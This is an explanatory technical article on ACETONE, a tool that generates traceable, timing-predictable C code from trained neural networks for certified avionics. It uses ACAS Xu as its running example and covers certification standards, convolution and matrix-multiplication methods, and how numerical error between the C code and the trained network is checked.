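# ACETONE: ONERA's generator of predictable C code from neural networks

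## What certification asks of a neural network on an aircraft

ACETONE is an open-source program that translates a trained neural network into C source code meant to run on board aircraft. The name is short for "Avionics C code generator for Neural Networks". Iryna De Albuquerque Silva and Claire Pagetti of ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, created it with Thomas Carle of IRIT, a computer science laboratory in Toulouse, and Adrien Gauffriau of the aircraft manufacturer Airbus. The project received French public money through ANITI, a Toulouse institute for artificial intelligence. *Automatic predictable C code generation of machine learning models for avionics systems* (De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues, 2021) describes a first version that handled only the simplest networks. *ACETONE* (De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues, 2022) presents the full framework and appeared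 at ECRTS, a European conference on real-time systems.

Before software can fly on a civil aircraft, an aviation authority must accept a documented argument that it is safe. That authority is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. At the time of the 2022 ACETONE paper, machine learning had no accepted development process that reached the confidence levels usual in safety-critical systems. ACETONE addresses the part of this problem that involves turning a network engineers have already trained and checked on the ground into the program that runs in the aircraft. Other evidence has to establish whether the network itself is good.

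### Training on the ground, inference on board

A neural network is a mathematical function built up from many small steps. In a feed-forward network, data flow from input to output without loops, through a series of layers. Each neuron in a fully connected layer multiplies every output of the previous layer by a number called a weight, sums the products, adds one more number called a bias, and applies an activation function to the result. A common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero and leaves the others alone. For a whole layer *l* this comes to

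x_l = σ(W_l · x_(l−1) + b_l)

where x_(l−1) is the list of outputs from the layer before, W_l the table of weights, b_l the list of biases and σ the activation function.

Training adjusts the network's weights and biases until its outputs fit a set of examples. Engineers do this offline, in a framework such as Keras or PyTorch. Only the inference model, which consists of the layers, weights, biases and activation functions, goes on the aircraft. Its weights no longer change, so the on-board computer evaluates a fixed formula and can in principle run the network as ordinary deterministic software.

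### What DO-178C expects of software

The standard guidance for airborne software is DO-178C, published in Europe as ED-12C. It requires more evidence when a failure could do more harm. Safety engineers assign each function a development assurance level (DAL) from A to E. *Thinking the Certification Process of Embedded ML-Based Aeronautical Components Using AIDGE* (Perotto, Fernandes Pires and colleagues, 2024) summarises the levels roughly as follows.

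| Level | Effect of a failure | Tracing of requirements |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: the aircraft cannot safely continue its flight or land | Down to the executable |
| B | Hazardous: serious injuries, perhaps deaths | Down to the source code |
| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin, perhaps injuries | Down to the source code |
| D | Minor: a small loss of safety margin | Verification by tests is enough |
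| E | No effect on the aircraft or the crew's workload | None |

Traceability means that a reviewer can link every piece of code to the part of the description that requires it. ANITI's *CertifAI* (2023), a presentation by the ACETONE team's research group, adds two further expectations, intensive testing and the ability to compute a tight worst-case execution time.

The worst-case execution time (WCET) of a program is the longest it can take to run on a given processor, whatever its input. Measurement alone rarely establishes the WCET, because tests may never produce the slowest combination of input and processor state. Static analysis instead computes an upper bound from the compiled program without running it. This bound matters more than the average execution time. Pearce, Yang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* that people sometimes take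 real-time execution to mean fast execution, which is not enough for safety-critical uses. A controller that usually responds in one millisecond but occasionally takes fifty is unsuitable for a system that needs every response within ten.

DO-178C also assumes that people specify the software's behaviour before anyone writes the code, which is not how machine learning works. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025) describe the problems with certifying such software. A network's behaviour emerges from its training data, so there is no chain of "shall" statements leading down to the code, and no engineer can say which requirement an individual weight fulfils. Structural coverage, the usual measure of how much of a program the tests have exercised, also becomes meaningless, because every input exercises all the neurons to some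 degree. A single test case can yield 100% coverage while demonstrating almost nothing. Engineers also train networks on powerful machines with software unsuited to avionics, and small discrepancies can appear when the network moves to the on-board computer.

A code generator cannot supply the missing requirements, but it can handle the move to the on-board computer and make traceability feasible again. The reviewer then traces each weight to its place in the network's description, rather than to the human intention behind it.

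### The EASA concept paper and ED-324 / ARP6983

Two documents are meant to fill the gap that DO-178C leaves. One is EASA's concept paper on artificial intelligence, which sets out what the agency expects of applicants while formal rules are being prepared. The other is an industry standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International has been drafting it since 2019. Both documents complement DO-178C, which still governs the software implementation.

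Conventional development follows a V, down from requirements to code and back up through verification. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) describes how both documents join two such Vs into a W. In the first V, engineers train the network and verify properties such as its accuracy, robustness and ability to generalise. In the second, they implement the network on the target hardware and verify that they have replicated it correctly.

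A document called the Machine Learning Model Description (MLMD) links the two halves. It records the network as a graph whose nodes are operations and whose edges are the data passing between them. As Valot and colleagues read the draft standard, the MLMD must unambiguously define each operation's function and the rules for combining operations, and the implementation must preserve that meaning. If it does, the engineers need not repeat the verification from the first V in the second.

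The saving is considerable compared with the two alternatives that Valot and colleagues consider. An applicant could repeat the whole verification on the target and fix whatever no longer holds. Or the applicant could reverse-engineer the training framework and re-implement its arithmetic identically, but this would be expensive and would cover only one version of a framework that changes regularly. ACETONE belongs to the second V, since it produces the implementation from a description of a finished network.

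Both documents cover only less critical functions. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, the first issue of the standard is limited to networks that are trained offline on labelled examples and do not keep learning in service. It cannot be used for functions that the safety assessment puts above level C. EASA likewise will not at first accept machine learning in components of level A or B, and according to Bezzecchi and colleagues it does not allow a lower level merely because the network is a small part of a larger system. The FAA has no equivalent general guidance and decides case by case. In an early example, it agreed with Collins Aerospace on a means of compliance for a compact network that suggests cruising altitudes to the pilot, a level D function chosen for its low stakes.

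Neither document was final in late 2026. EASA published Issue 2 of the concept paper in March 2024 and Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 (EASA, 2026, *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*). The new issue, which was open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026), adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems whose human user is remote or absent. EASA issued its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025 and closed comments in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal is to adapt the general framework to individual fields of aviation.

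The date for ED-324 has slipped more than once. A first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the third quarter of 2026 as the target. In late October, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, due on 31 December.

ACETONE's designers have been working towards guidance that is not yet final. ANITI reports that the group also contributes to this guidance, ED-324, particularly to the part on implementation. The tool is therefore a good indication of what the drafters intend, but its close fit with the draft does not independently confirm that either is sound.

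### Four objectives

In her doctoral thesis, *Implémentation certifiable et efficace de réseaux de neurones sur des systèmes embarqués*, De Albuquerque Silva (2024) selected from these requirements four objectives that are hard to meet with the usual way of developing machine-learning software. She does not present them as the whole of certification.

The first is a precise and unambiguous description of what the inference model computes. Naming the layers is not enough, because training frameworks differ in how they carry out a convolution, which slides a small table of weights across an image. Some implementations start from the top left of the matrix and some from the bottom right, and they pad its edges in different ways. De Albuquerque Silva therefore began by writing out each type of layer as a mathematical function.

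The second objective is semantics preservation, with traceability from the description to the executable. Semantics preservation means that the generated code computes the same function as the inference model, up to a stated numerical error. Some error must be allowed because computers round their results, and the rounding can change with the order of the operations. The goal of traceability down to the executable goes beyond what the table above requires at level C, the highest level that the draft standard admits.

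The third requirement is predictable timing. An analyst must be able to derive a worst-case execution time (WCET) for the code, which in practice rules out many common programming habits.

The last objective, efficient use of the available hardware, can conflict with the others. Programmers normally speed up a neural network by calling ready-made linear algebra libraries, but De Albuquerque Silva found these libraries incompatible with avionics requirements. Any speedup has to come from code that remains traceable and whose timing can still be analysed.

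### Why ordinary runtimes do not qualify

TensorFlow, which Keras ran on in the team's experiments, normally runs a network through an engine instead of turning it into a separate program. The engine reads the computation graph, a data structure that describes the network, and executes its operations, allocating memory as it goes. On an aircraft, the engine would be part of the flight software, and the applicant would have to justify all of it, including the parts a given network never uses. Static analysis is also unlikely to find a useful bound on the execution time, because the time needed to allocate memory depends on what the program has requested and released before.

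Hardware is another obstacle. Most implementations run on graphics processors (GPUs) or dedicated machine-learning chips. In their 2021 paper, De Albuquerque Silva and colleagues considered these incompatible with certification and chose general-purpose multi-core processors instead, such as NXP's T1042 and Kalray's Coolidge, knowing that execution would be slower.

The open-source code of TensorFlow and PyTorch is also of little help, because deploying a network on the target hardware requires additional modules that, according to Perotto and colleagues, are either proprietary or opaque in their operation. Chip makers face a similar difficulty. NXP's eIQ and Kalray's KaNN, which run networks on the companies' own processors, cannot accept every input format because that would require reverse-engineering the libraries inside the training frameworks.

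The team chose to generate, for each network, a C program that runs it without an interpreter. Others had tried this before, and the team compared ACETONE with two existing tools. Keras2c is a library that converts Keras networks into C and relies only on the C standard library. It supports a wide range of layers but needs dynamic memory allocation for large networks. TVM is a compiler that takes models from several training frameworks and produces optimised low-level code for many kinds of hardware. The team used uTVM, its version for microcontrollers, with a static C runtime. Pearce and colleagues also generated C code from Keras networks, but for Patmos, a research processor designed to make timing easy to analyse, whereas the ACETONE team wanted to use commercial processors.

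### The running example: ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses an intruding aircraft's relative position and speed to choose one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. The original design looks up each advisory's score in precomputed tables. Stanford researchers proposed replacing the tables with neural networks, which according to ANITI cuts the memory needed from 4 gigabytes to 3 megabytes.

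The Stanford design uses 45 networks and selects one based on the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has five inputs (the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds) and five outputs, one score per advisory.

The example also shows why the second half of the W matters. Engineers can check a network against the tables. ANITI's researchers divided the input space into small boxes and tried to prove, for each box, that the network could choose only advisories that the table would also give there. With both speeds held fixed, there were 304,000 boxes. For one published network, the computation took five days and proved this for 84% of the boxes; for a network trained differently, it took 26 minutes and proved it for 92%. The researchers' design includes a safety net for cases where the network does not replicate the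 table well. These proofs concern the trained network, and they apply to the aircraft only if the C code computes the same function.

The ACETONE team tested networks of two shapes, both with ReLU in the hidden layers (those between input and output) and no transformation of the output scores. The regular shape has six hidden layers of 50 neurons. Multiplying the sizes of each pair of neighbouring layers and adding the results gives 5 × 50 + 5 × (50 × 50) + 50 × 5 = 13,000 weights. The decreasing shape has five hidden layers of 128, 128, 64, 32 and 16 neurons, which gives 27,856 weights. Including biases, at four bytes per number, a regular network occupies about 53 kilobytes and a decreasing one about 113. Forty-five regular networks would need about 2.4 megabytes, in line with ANITI's figure of 3.

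## Generating the C code

ACETONE turns a model file into C in fixed steps. A parser reads the file, a scheduler orders the layers, and a generator writes C code for each layer from a template. Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026) describe the current version in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*.

These steps are shaped by the need for traceability and predictable timing. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti, 2023) explains that, for timing to be predictable, developers must decide the memory allocation, the assignment of work to processors and the order of operations before the program runs.

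### From model file to C function

ACETONE accepts four input formats. NNet is a plain-text format made for collision avoidance networks like those of ACAS Xu. ONNX is an open format for exchanging networks between tools, and H5 is a binary format in which Keras saves models. The fourth is ACETONE's own JSON format, and the tool can convert H5 files into it. The team started with JSON in 2021 because people can read it, it isn't tied to a training framework, and the team could add any information needed to define a layer's meaning exactly.

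Any ambiguity in the input file affects every later step. Gauffriau and colleagues give the example of max pooling, a layer that slides a small window over an image and keeps the largest value in each position. If the image's size is not a multiple of the window's, the edges need padding. With a 2-by-2 window and the option called "same", Keras pads only the right and bottom edges. PyTorch takes one or two integers and always pads opposite edges equally. Neither setting translates directly into the other, so a correct conversion has to add a separate padding layer that specifies the width for each of the four edges.

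The team's members have not settled on one exchange format. In 2023, Gauffriau and colleagues preferred NNEF, a text format whose published specification formally defines nearly all of its operations. In 2025, Valot and colleagues, again including Pagetti, based their model descriptions on ONNX because most popular training frameworks support it. ACETONE accepts ONNX, the more widely used format, and does not list NNEF among its inputs.

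The parser reads the file and creates one Python object per layer. Each object records the layer's operation, the layers that produce its inputs and the layers that use its output. The objects form a graph like the one in the draft standard's model description, so a reviewer can compare the two layer by layer.

The scheduler then sorts the layers topologically, so that each comes after all the layers it depends on. A chain of layers has only one such order, but a network with parallel branches has several equally correct ones, and ACETONE picks one when it generates the code. The order is therefore fixed before the code runs on the aircraft's computer, and an analyst has only one sequence to examine.

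The generator goes through the sorted list and fills in a C template for each layer. For a fully connected layer, the code loops over the neurons and, for each neuron, over its inputs. The template also fixes the order of the additions, which the usual matrix formula leaves open. Users can replace a default template with their own, for instance to suit a particular processor, but they would then have to justify that code themselves.

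A contribution to Aidge, an open-source framework for deploying neural networks, reuses ACETONE's templates for five kinds of layer. According to Eclipse Aidge's *Initial import of AIDGE ACETONE export*, the developers checked the results for each layer and on the ACAS model, but the convolution results did not yet match those of Aidge's own implementations.

ACETONE puts the filled-in templates one after another into a single C function, the inference function. This function first copies the external input into an array. Each layer then computes its result into an output array, and a short loop copies that result to where the next layer reads its input. A last loop copies the final values to the function's output. In the extract Aït-Aïssa and colleagues print for LeNet-5, a small network that recognises handwritten digits, a comment with the layer's name precedes each block.

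The arrays are static, so the compiler reserves their memory before the program starts and the program never allocates more. Layers on the same branch share input and output arrays, which limits the memory needed. ACETONE also stores all data as one-dimensional arrays, whatever their shape in the original network. A reshape layer therefore takes no time, because it only reinterprets the same numbers with different dimensions. Copying data between layers takes some time, but it uses plain loops whose number of iterations is known in advance.

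### The 2021 prototype

The first version instead had a core of 93 lines of hand-written C that stayed the same for every network. These lines contained a general inference function, which looped through the layers, and the activation functions ReLU, sigmoid and hyperbolic tangent. The team described this version in ETR's *Session des doctorants* (2021), the proceedings of a doctoral session at a French summer school on real-time systems.

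Only the data changed from one network to the next. A Python script read the JSON file and wrote header files with the number of layers and neurons per layer, plus a C file with the weights and other global variables. To switch from a regular ACAS Xu network to a decreasing one, an engineer would generate new data files and compile them with the same 93 lines of code.

The prototype's design was attractive for certification because reviewers could study the short core once and reuse their work. But it depended on all layers doing the same calculation with different sizes, so it handled only fully connected networks. Convolution, pooling and branches each need their own code. The template design supports them, but the code it generates is longer and differs from network to network. This code does show the network's structure directly, whereas a reader of the prototype's code had to work it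 out from a general loop and tables of sizes.

The prototype produced smaller but slower programs than Keras2c. For the decreasing ACAS Xu network, the prototype's compiled program took up 160 kilobytes, against 679 for Keras2c's, and needed 805 microseconds on average to compute an output, against 32. For the regular network, the times were 366 and 20 microseconds. Keras2c's programs were thus about 25 and 18 times faster, though the ETR paper calls their times only "slightly better". The team timed the programs with C's standard clock function, which it considered good only for showing tendencies, but clock error is unlikely to explain differences this large.

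### Running the ACAS Xu example

ACETONE is now a Python package, `acetone-nnet`, under the GNU Lesser General Public License. De Albuquerque Silva and colleagues maintain its repository, which includes a decreasing ACAS Xu network, a file of 1,000 test inputs and the outputs that Keras computed for them. An engineer can go from the model file to a checked program in four steps.

1. **Generate.** The command `acetone_generate` takes the network's JSON file, a name for the inference function, an output directory, and the test inputs with their number. It writes the C source files and the instructions for compiling them. The example also selects a convolution algorithm, which makes no difference here because the network has no convolutions.
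2. **Compile.** The standard tool `make` builds an executable from the generated files.
3. **Execute.** The engineer runs the program, which computes the network's five advisory scores for each test input and saves them in a text file.
4. **Compare.** The command `acetone_compare` takes this file and the one from Keras and compares the 1,000 results.

This program runs on an ordinary computer and includes code to read the tests and save the results. Only the inference function and its weights are intended for the aircraft.

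The repository has the same sequence for a trained LeNet-5, again with 1,000 inputs. Newcomers can start one step earlier with a separate script that builds an example LeNet-5 in Keras, saves it as H5 and JSON, creates a random input and records Keras's output as the reference. For the 2022 version, De Albuquerque Silva and colleagues also published a Docker image, a 1.3-gigabyte package containing the code and every tool it needs, so others could repeat part of the paper's experiments without matching software versions by hand.

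### Which networks ACETONE accepts

The package page of De Albuquerque Silva and colleagues lists what the tool could handle on 26 March 2024.

| Kind of operation | Supported |
|---|---|
| Main layers | Fully connected, two-dimensional convolution, maximum and average pooling |
| Normalisation | Batch normalisation, local response normalisation, Keras normalisation layers |
| Arithmetic | Matrix multiplication, dot product, addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, average, minimum, maximum, clipping |
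| Rearranging data | Flatten, reshape, permute, concatenate, gather, unsqueeze, resize, pad |
| Activation functions | Linear, ReLU, hyperbolic tangent, sigmoid, softmax, exponential, logarithm |

The tool also accepts dropout layers, which disable random neurons during training and do nothing afterwards. It supports four kinds of padding (constant, edge, reflect and wrap), so a converted model can include an explicit rule for handling the borders of an image.

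The page described the supported networks as sequential, although the list already included concatenation, which joins the outputs of separate branches. By 2026 branching was possible, since Aït-Aïssa and colleagues had generated code for a network based on GoogleNet, an image classifier in which groups of four parallel branches process the same data and then merge.

ACETONE does not support recurrent networks. Some of their layers, such as LSTM (long short-term memory) layers, take their own earlier output as input. A graph with such a loop has no topological order, and the generated function would have to store state between calls. The 2024 list has no recurrent layers, and in 2026 Aït-Aïssa and colleagues still assumed a feed-forward network, either convolutional or fully connected. The list also lacks attention layers, the main component of today's large language models.

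### Choosing a convolution algorithm

For most layers, the user accepts the template. For convolution, the user can choose among three algorithms, named `6loops`, `std_gemm` and `indirect_gemm` on the command line. They compute the same mathematical result but use memory differently.

The first layer of LeNet-5 makes a convenient example. As Gauffriau and colleagues specify it, the input is a single-channel image of 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 values. The layer has six filters, each a table of 5 by 5 weights, which move one pixel at a time with no padding. A filter therefore fits in 32 − 5 + 1 = 28 positions in each direction, or 784 positions in all. At each one, the program multiplies 25 weights by the 25 pixels beneath them and adds up the products. For six filters this takes

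6 × 784 × 25 = 117,600 multiplications

and produces 6 × 784 = 4,704 outputs.

The direct method writes this calculation as six nested loops over the filters, the rows and columns of the output, the channels of the input, and the rows and columns of the filter. It needs almost no extra memory, and it is the easiest version to review because it follows the mathematical definition closely. But the program jumps around in memory because it moves to another row of the image after every five pixels. It also goes through the whole image again for each filter.

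Standard GEMM (general matrix-matrix multiplication) first rearranges the data. The program copies the 25 pixels under the filter at each position into one column of a new table, the patch matrix. It writes the weights of each filter as one row of another table. Multiplying the two gives all the outputs at once:

(6 × 25 weights) · (25 × 784 patches) = (6 × 784 outputs)

The number of multiplications is still 117,600, but the program runs faster because it reads long runs of neighbouring values, which processors do much faster than fetching scattered ones. It also uses more memory, because neighbouring patches overlap and the program copies most pixels many times. The patch matrix holds 25 × 784 = 19,600 values, 19 times as many as the image. At four bytes per value, it takes up about 78 kilobytes, compared with 4 for the image.

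Indirect GEMM avoids copying the pixels by using a table of addresses that shows where each value of the patch matrix is in the original image. These addresses depend only on the layer's shape and the input array's location, so a program with static arrays can set them once, while the standard method has to copy new pixels for every image. However, each access takes an extra step, and the table needs memory. For an image with a single channel, the table can be as large as the patch matrix it replaces.

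Both GEMM methods come in four variants, `nn`, `nt`, `tn` and `tt`. The letters indicate whether each matrix is stored normally or transposed, with rows and columns swapped. This changes which values are next to each other in memory and so affects the speed.

The team added the GEMM methods in 2023, after finding that the original ACETONE's convolutions met the avionics requirements but were inefficient. In *Certifiable and efficient implementation of machine learning algorithms on avionics systems*, De Albuquerque Silva, Pagetti and colleagues (2023) report that the change reduced measured execution time by 50% on average compared with ACETONE's earlier convolutions. This figure is not a comparison with other tools, and it does not apply to ACAS Xu, whose networks contain no convolutions. Engineers whose target hardware has very little memory might still prefer the six loops.

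### Faster matrix multiplication

Once a convolution has become a matrix multiplication, that multiplication is worth speeding up. The main obstacle is slow memory access. A cache is a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data, and a cache miss occurs when the processor needs data that is not in the cache and has to wait for a slower memory. The team's test chip, a Texas Instruments Keystone II with Arm Cortex-A15 cores, has a 32-kilobyte first-level data cache. Even the patch matrix of LeNet-5's first layer is more than twice that size.

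The usual remedy is blocking, where the program divides the matrices into pieces small enough to fit in the caches and does as much work as possible on each piece before loading the next. De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues adapted an existing blocked algorithm for safety-critical systems in *A Predictable SIMD Library for GEMM Routines*, presented at the real-time systems conference RTAS in 2024. SIMD (single instruction, multiple data) instructions carry out the same operation on several numbers at once, or four 32-bit numbers on the Cortex-A15.

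The library has three parts. A packing routine copies each block into a buffer in the order the program will later read it. The macro-kernel selects which strips of the two blocks to multiply next. The micro-kernel multiplies two strips and keeps the partial results in registers, the processor's own storage. For a four-by-four result tile, it would load four numbers from each strip, form all sixteen products, add the products to the tile, and move on to the next eight numbers.

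High-performance libraries normally leave part of this work to an optimising compiler, which rearranges instructions and removes unnecessary ones. That makes it harder to trace the executable back to the source, so the team switched optimisation off. Without optimisation, the compiler handles even the special C functions for SIMD instructions inefficiently, according to the team's 2024 talk of the same title. So they wrote the critical instructions in assembly language and told the compiler which variables to keep in registers.

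De Albuquerque Silva, Pagetti and colleagues report that this approach reduces measured execution time by 98% on average, which makes the code about fifty times faster. The best case in the RTAS talk is 99%. The baseline in the talk is unoptimised code, also compiled without optimisation. This baseline is slow because an unoptimised program constantly moves values between registers and memory, and an ordinary compiler would have achieved part of the gain automatically. The figure is relevant to a developer who has to leave compiler optimisation off, but it does not show that the library matches the fastest ones available. It also cannot be added to the 50% from the change to GEMM, which has a different baseline.

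#### Predicting cache misses

To meet the team's objectives, the code had to be fast and also let an analyst determine how often it will have to wait for memory. Because the code has no if-then-else branches, its sequence of memory accesses depends only on the sizes of the matrices and blocks. The team could therefore derive formulas for the worst-case number of misses in the first-level cache, provided that the data follow certain rules.

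One of these rules concerns the length of a matrix row. The cache loads memory in lines of 64 bytes, or sixteen 32-bit numbers. It has 256 sets, each with room for two lines, and a line's address determines which set it goes into. The packing routine reads a narrow strip down the matrix, taking four numbers from each row, and later comes back for the next four. If a row is *r* lines long, the line needed from row *i* goes into set

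(*s* + *i* × *r*) mod 256

where *s* is the set for the first row. Suppose *r* is 16. The strip then uses only 16 of the 256 sets, and lines push each other out before the program returns for their remaining numbers. With one line of padding, *r* becomes 17. Since 17 and 256 have no common factor, 256 successive rows go into 256 different sets. The authors accordingly pad each row to an odd number of lines and read strips 256 rows high. The program then loads each line only once, the theoretical minimum.

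The team compared the formulas' predictions with misses counted on the chip. The formulas overestimated the misses, which is safe in a worst-case analysis. The excess was at most 0.03% for packing, while for the multiplication itself it averaged 5% and reached 13% for one configuration with small blocks.

Choosing the block sizes by these rules also reduced the number of misses by up to 60% compared with the same routine without such tuning, but only when packing one of the two matrices. According to De Albuquerque Silva and colleagues, following the predictability rules made the program 2.54% slower on average than using blocked multiplication that does not follow them.

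The formulas do not yet cover the chip's larger second-level cache, which discards lines at random. The authors also left to later work the complete static timing analysis, which would use the miss counts as an input. The library is not one of the convolution options in ACETONE's current instructions, so a user who selects `std_gemm` should not expect the 98% reduction. The authors planned to generate multiplication code automatically for each processor and matrix size, instead of using one general library.

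## Checking that the code computes what the trained network computed

Two programs can implement the same network correctly and still produce different outputs, because they follow different conventions or round differently. Engineers have to eliminate the differences in convention, but they can usually only limit the rounding differences, so they need to decide how much error is acceptable.

### Where the differences come from

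Differences in padding conventions can go unnoticed. For example, a max pooling window two pixels wide can move two pixels at a time over a row with the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. With the option "same", Keras adds one padding value on the right, so the windows hold (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, padding), and the outputs are 2, 4 and 5. With a padding of one, PyTorch adds a value at each end, so the windows hold (padding, 1), (2, 3) and (4, 5), and the outputs are 1, 3 and 5. Both produce three numbers, so checking the output size would not reveal that the code used the wrong convention.

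Rounding differences are subtler. Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a machine keeps three decimal digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 → 100 + 0.4 → 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) → 100 + 0.8 → 101

The ACAS Xu networks use single precision, a 32-bit format that keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. Because of rounding, the order of additions can change the result. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 twice leaves it unchanged, but adding the two 1s first and then adding their sum gives 16,777,218. A neuron in the second hidden layer of the decreasing ACAS Xu network adds up 128 products, and Keras and the C program may add them in different orders.

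Activation functions such as the hyperbolic tangent are another source of differences. Programs usually approximate them with polynomials, and as the ETR paper points out, Python and C use different mathematical libraries.

Even the same C source can give different results on two machines, because the compiler and processor affect rounding, as Valot and colleagues describe. Some processors have a fused multiply-add instruction, which calculates *x* × *y* + *z* and rounds only once. With three decimal digits, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 comes to 0 if the machine rounds the product first, but 0.0001 if it rounds only at the end. Some processors also keep more digits of a number in a register than in memory, so an intermediate result is rounded when the compiler runs out of registers and moves it to memory. A C programmer can force this rounding every time by declaring the variable `volatile`.

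### Review and tests instead of a proof

The ACETONE team deals with these differences by setting two requirements (Aït-Aïssa et al., 2026). The generated code has to carry out the operations in the model's description, and its outputs have to match the training framework's to within numerical error.

The first requirement relies on the mathematical definitions of the layers. Gauffriau and colleagues, for example, define max pooling with padding as two functions, one applied after the other. The padding function takes four widths, for the top, bottom, left and right edges, and a value to fill them with. The pooling function takes the size of the window and the step by which it moves. For a padded image *n* pixels wide, a window *k* wide and a step of *s*, the output has

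⌊(*n* − *k*) / *s*⌋ + 1

columns, where the brackets mean rounding down, and each output is the largest value in its window. The fill value is the lowest number the format can represent, so padding never wins. The whole network is then the composition of its layers' functions.

To check that the C code computes this function, the team reviewed the code and ran many tests. The ETR paper mentions that they could instead have written a formal proof in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. Other researchers had used Coq to verify Vélus, a compiler for the control-software language Lustre. The ACETONE team chose reviews and tests because DO-178C accepts them, though they conceded that this choice "may be less sound".

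Testing is a reasonable choice for a tool meant to fit existing certification practice, but tests cover only the inputs the engineers try. A proof that the C code follows the mathematical description could have covered every input. The team would still have needed some comparison with Keras, because the proof could not by itself have shown that the description matches what Keras computes.

### The 2021 test campaign

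For each test input, the team measures the maximum error, which is the largest absolute difference between the C program's outputs and Keras's.

The 2021 campaign covered 100 network architectures, with 1,000 test inputs each. The networks had between 3 and 100 layers, up to 512 neurons per hidden layer, and four kinds of activation function. They used integers or floating-point numbers in single or double precision (64 bits). The team also tested ten ACAS Xu networks, five of each shape. The ETR paper gives results for six architectures, including one network of each ACAS Xu shape, because the five networks of each shape were very similar.

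| Network | Activation | Number format | Maximum error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hidden layers of 512 neurons | ReLU | Double precision | 0 |
| 8 hidden layers of 64 neurons | Hyperbolic tangent | Double precision | 0.0000000000000002 |
| Layers of varying size, up to 128 neurons | Sigmoid | Single precision | 0.00000006 |
| Same shape as the decreasing ACAS Xu network | ReLU | Integer | 0 |
| ACAS Xu, regular | ReLU | Single precision | 0 |
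| ACAS Xu, decreasing | ReLU | Single precision | 0.0046 |

The unrounded errors for the hyperbolic tangent and sigmoid networks are 2⁻⁵² and 2⁻²⁴, about the smallest steps that the two formats allow between numbers near 1. The team attributes these errors to the use of different mathematical libraries.

The decreasing ACAS Xu network is harder to explain. Its error is almost 80,000 times that of the sigmoid network, which uses the same number format. ReLU needs no mathematical library, and the regular network showed no error. The authors wrote that they were "a bit surprised" and would investigate.

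The integer network of the same shape had no error. Adding integers is exact unless they overflow, so this suggests that the C code handles the shape correctly and that the problem comes from rounding. Keras2c, which other people wrote, had almost the same maximum error as ACETONE on the decreasing network (0.004638672 against 0.004641999) and, like ACETONE, had no error on the regular one. The cause is therefore probably something the two C programs share, such as the exported weights or the order of additions, rather than a mistake specific to ACETONE.

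The size of the network's scores may also matter, because the maximum error is an absolute difference. In De Albuquerque Silva and colleagues' slides for the same session, ACETONE's error is 0.004638672, the figure that the paper gives for Keras2c. This equals 19/4096 to the last digit shown, and single-precision numbers between 2,048 and 4,096 are 1/4096 apart. If the scores are about that large, the error is only one or two parts per million of a score, and ordinary rounding over six layers of sums could produce that. The ETR paper does not give the range of the scores, so this is a conjecture. The exact zeros also need explaining, since they suggest that Keras and the C program rounded alike in all 1,000 tests, even with sums of 512 products.

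For ACAS Xu, the error matters in practice if it changes the advisory. If each score is off by at most 0.0046, the two best advisories can swap places only when their scores are within 0.0093 of each other. The team did not report how often that happened. The 2022 Docker image from De Albuquerque Silva and colleagues includes a semantics-preservation check for both ACETONE and Keras2c.

### How much error is acceptable?

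In 2021, the team wanted the generated code to behave exactly like Keras or, failing that, as closely as possible. Valot and colleagues at Airbus Helicopters and ONERA proposed in 2025 to derive the acceptable error from the requirements the network must meet.

Let *f*(*x*) be the correct answer for an input *x*, *f*₁(*x*) the trained network's output in its training framework, and *f*₂(*x*) the program's output on the target hardware. Before implementation, data scientists check *f*₁ against *f* with several metrics, such as the largest or average error, each with a limit. Under Valot and colleagues' definition, the program preserves the network's semantics if it implements the model description and *f*₂ stays within the same limits.

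The implementation engineers check *f*₂ against *f*₁ rather than against the correct answers. For each metric, they calculate an error margin ε such that *f*₂ is sure to meet the limit if it never differs from *f*₁ by more than ε.

The calculation is simplest when the metric is the largest error. For any input,

|*f*(*x*) − *f*₂(*x*)| ≤ |*f*(*x*) − *f*₁(*x*)| + |*f*₁(*x*) − *f*₂(*x*)|

In other words, the program's error is at most the trained network's error plus the difference between program and network. Let *E* be the trained network's largest error on the test data and *R* the limit. The program's error then stays within *R* on those data if

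|*f*₁(*x*) − *f*₂(*x*)| ≤ ε, where ε = *R* − *E*

In one of Valot and colleagues' examples, a network estimates an aircraft's weight. Its largest error was 0.55 and the limit was 1.0, which left a margin of 0.44 after allowing for rounding. A network that only just meets its limit has a margin of zero, so the program must reproduce its outputs exactly.

Classifiers need a different calculation, because a small change in the scores either changes the chosen class or has no effect. Valot and colleagues suggest trying several values of ε, working out the lowest accuracy each could cause, and picking the largest value that still meets the requirement. Engineers could do the same for ACAS Xu by counting how many advisories a given error could change.

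#### Four levels of description

A program usually matches the trained network more closely when the description specifies more of the calculation. Valot and colleagues distinguish four semantic levels, each of which includes the ones before it.

| Level | What the description specifies | A question it settles |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | Mathematical functions on ideal numbers | Which edges of the image get padding? |
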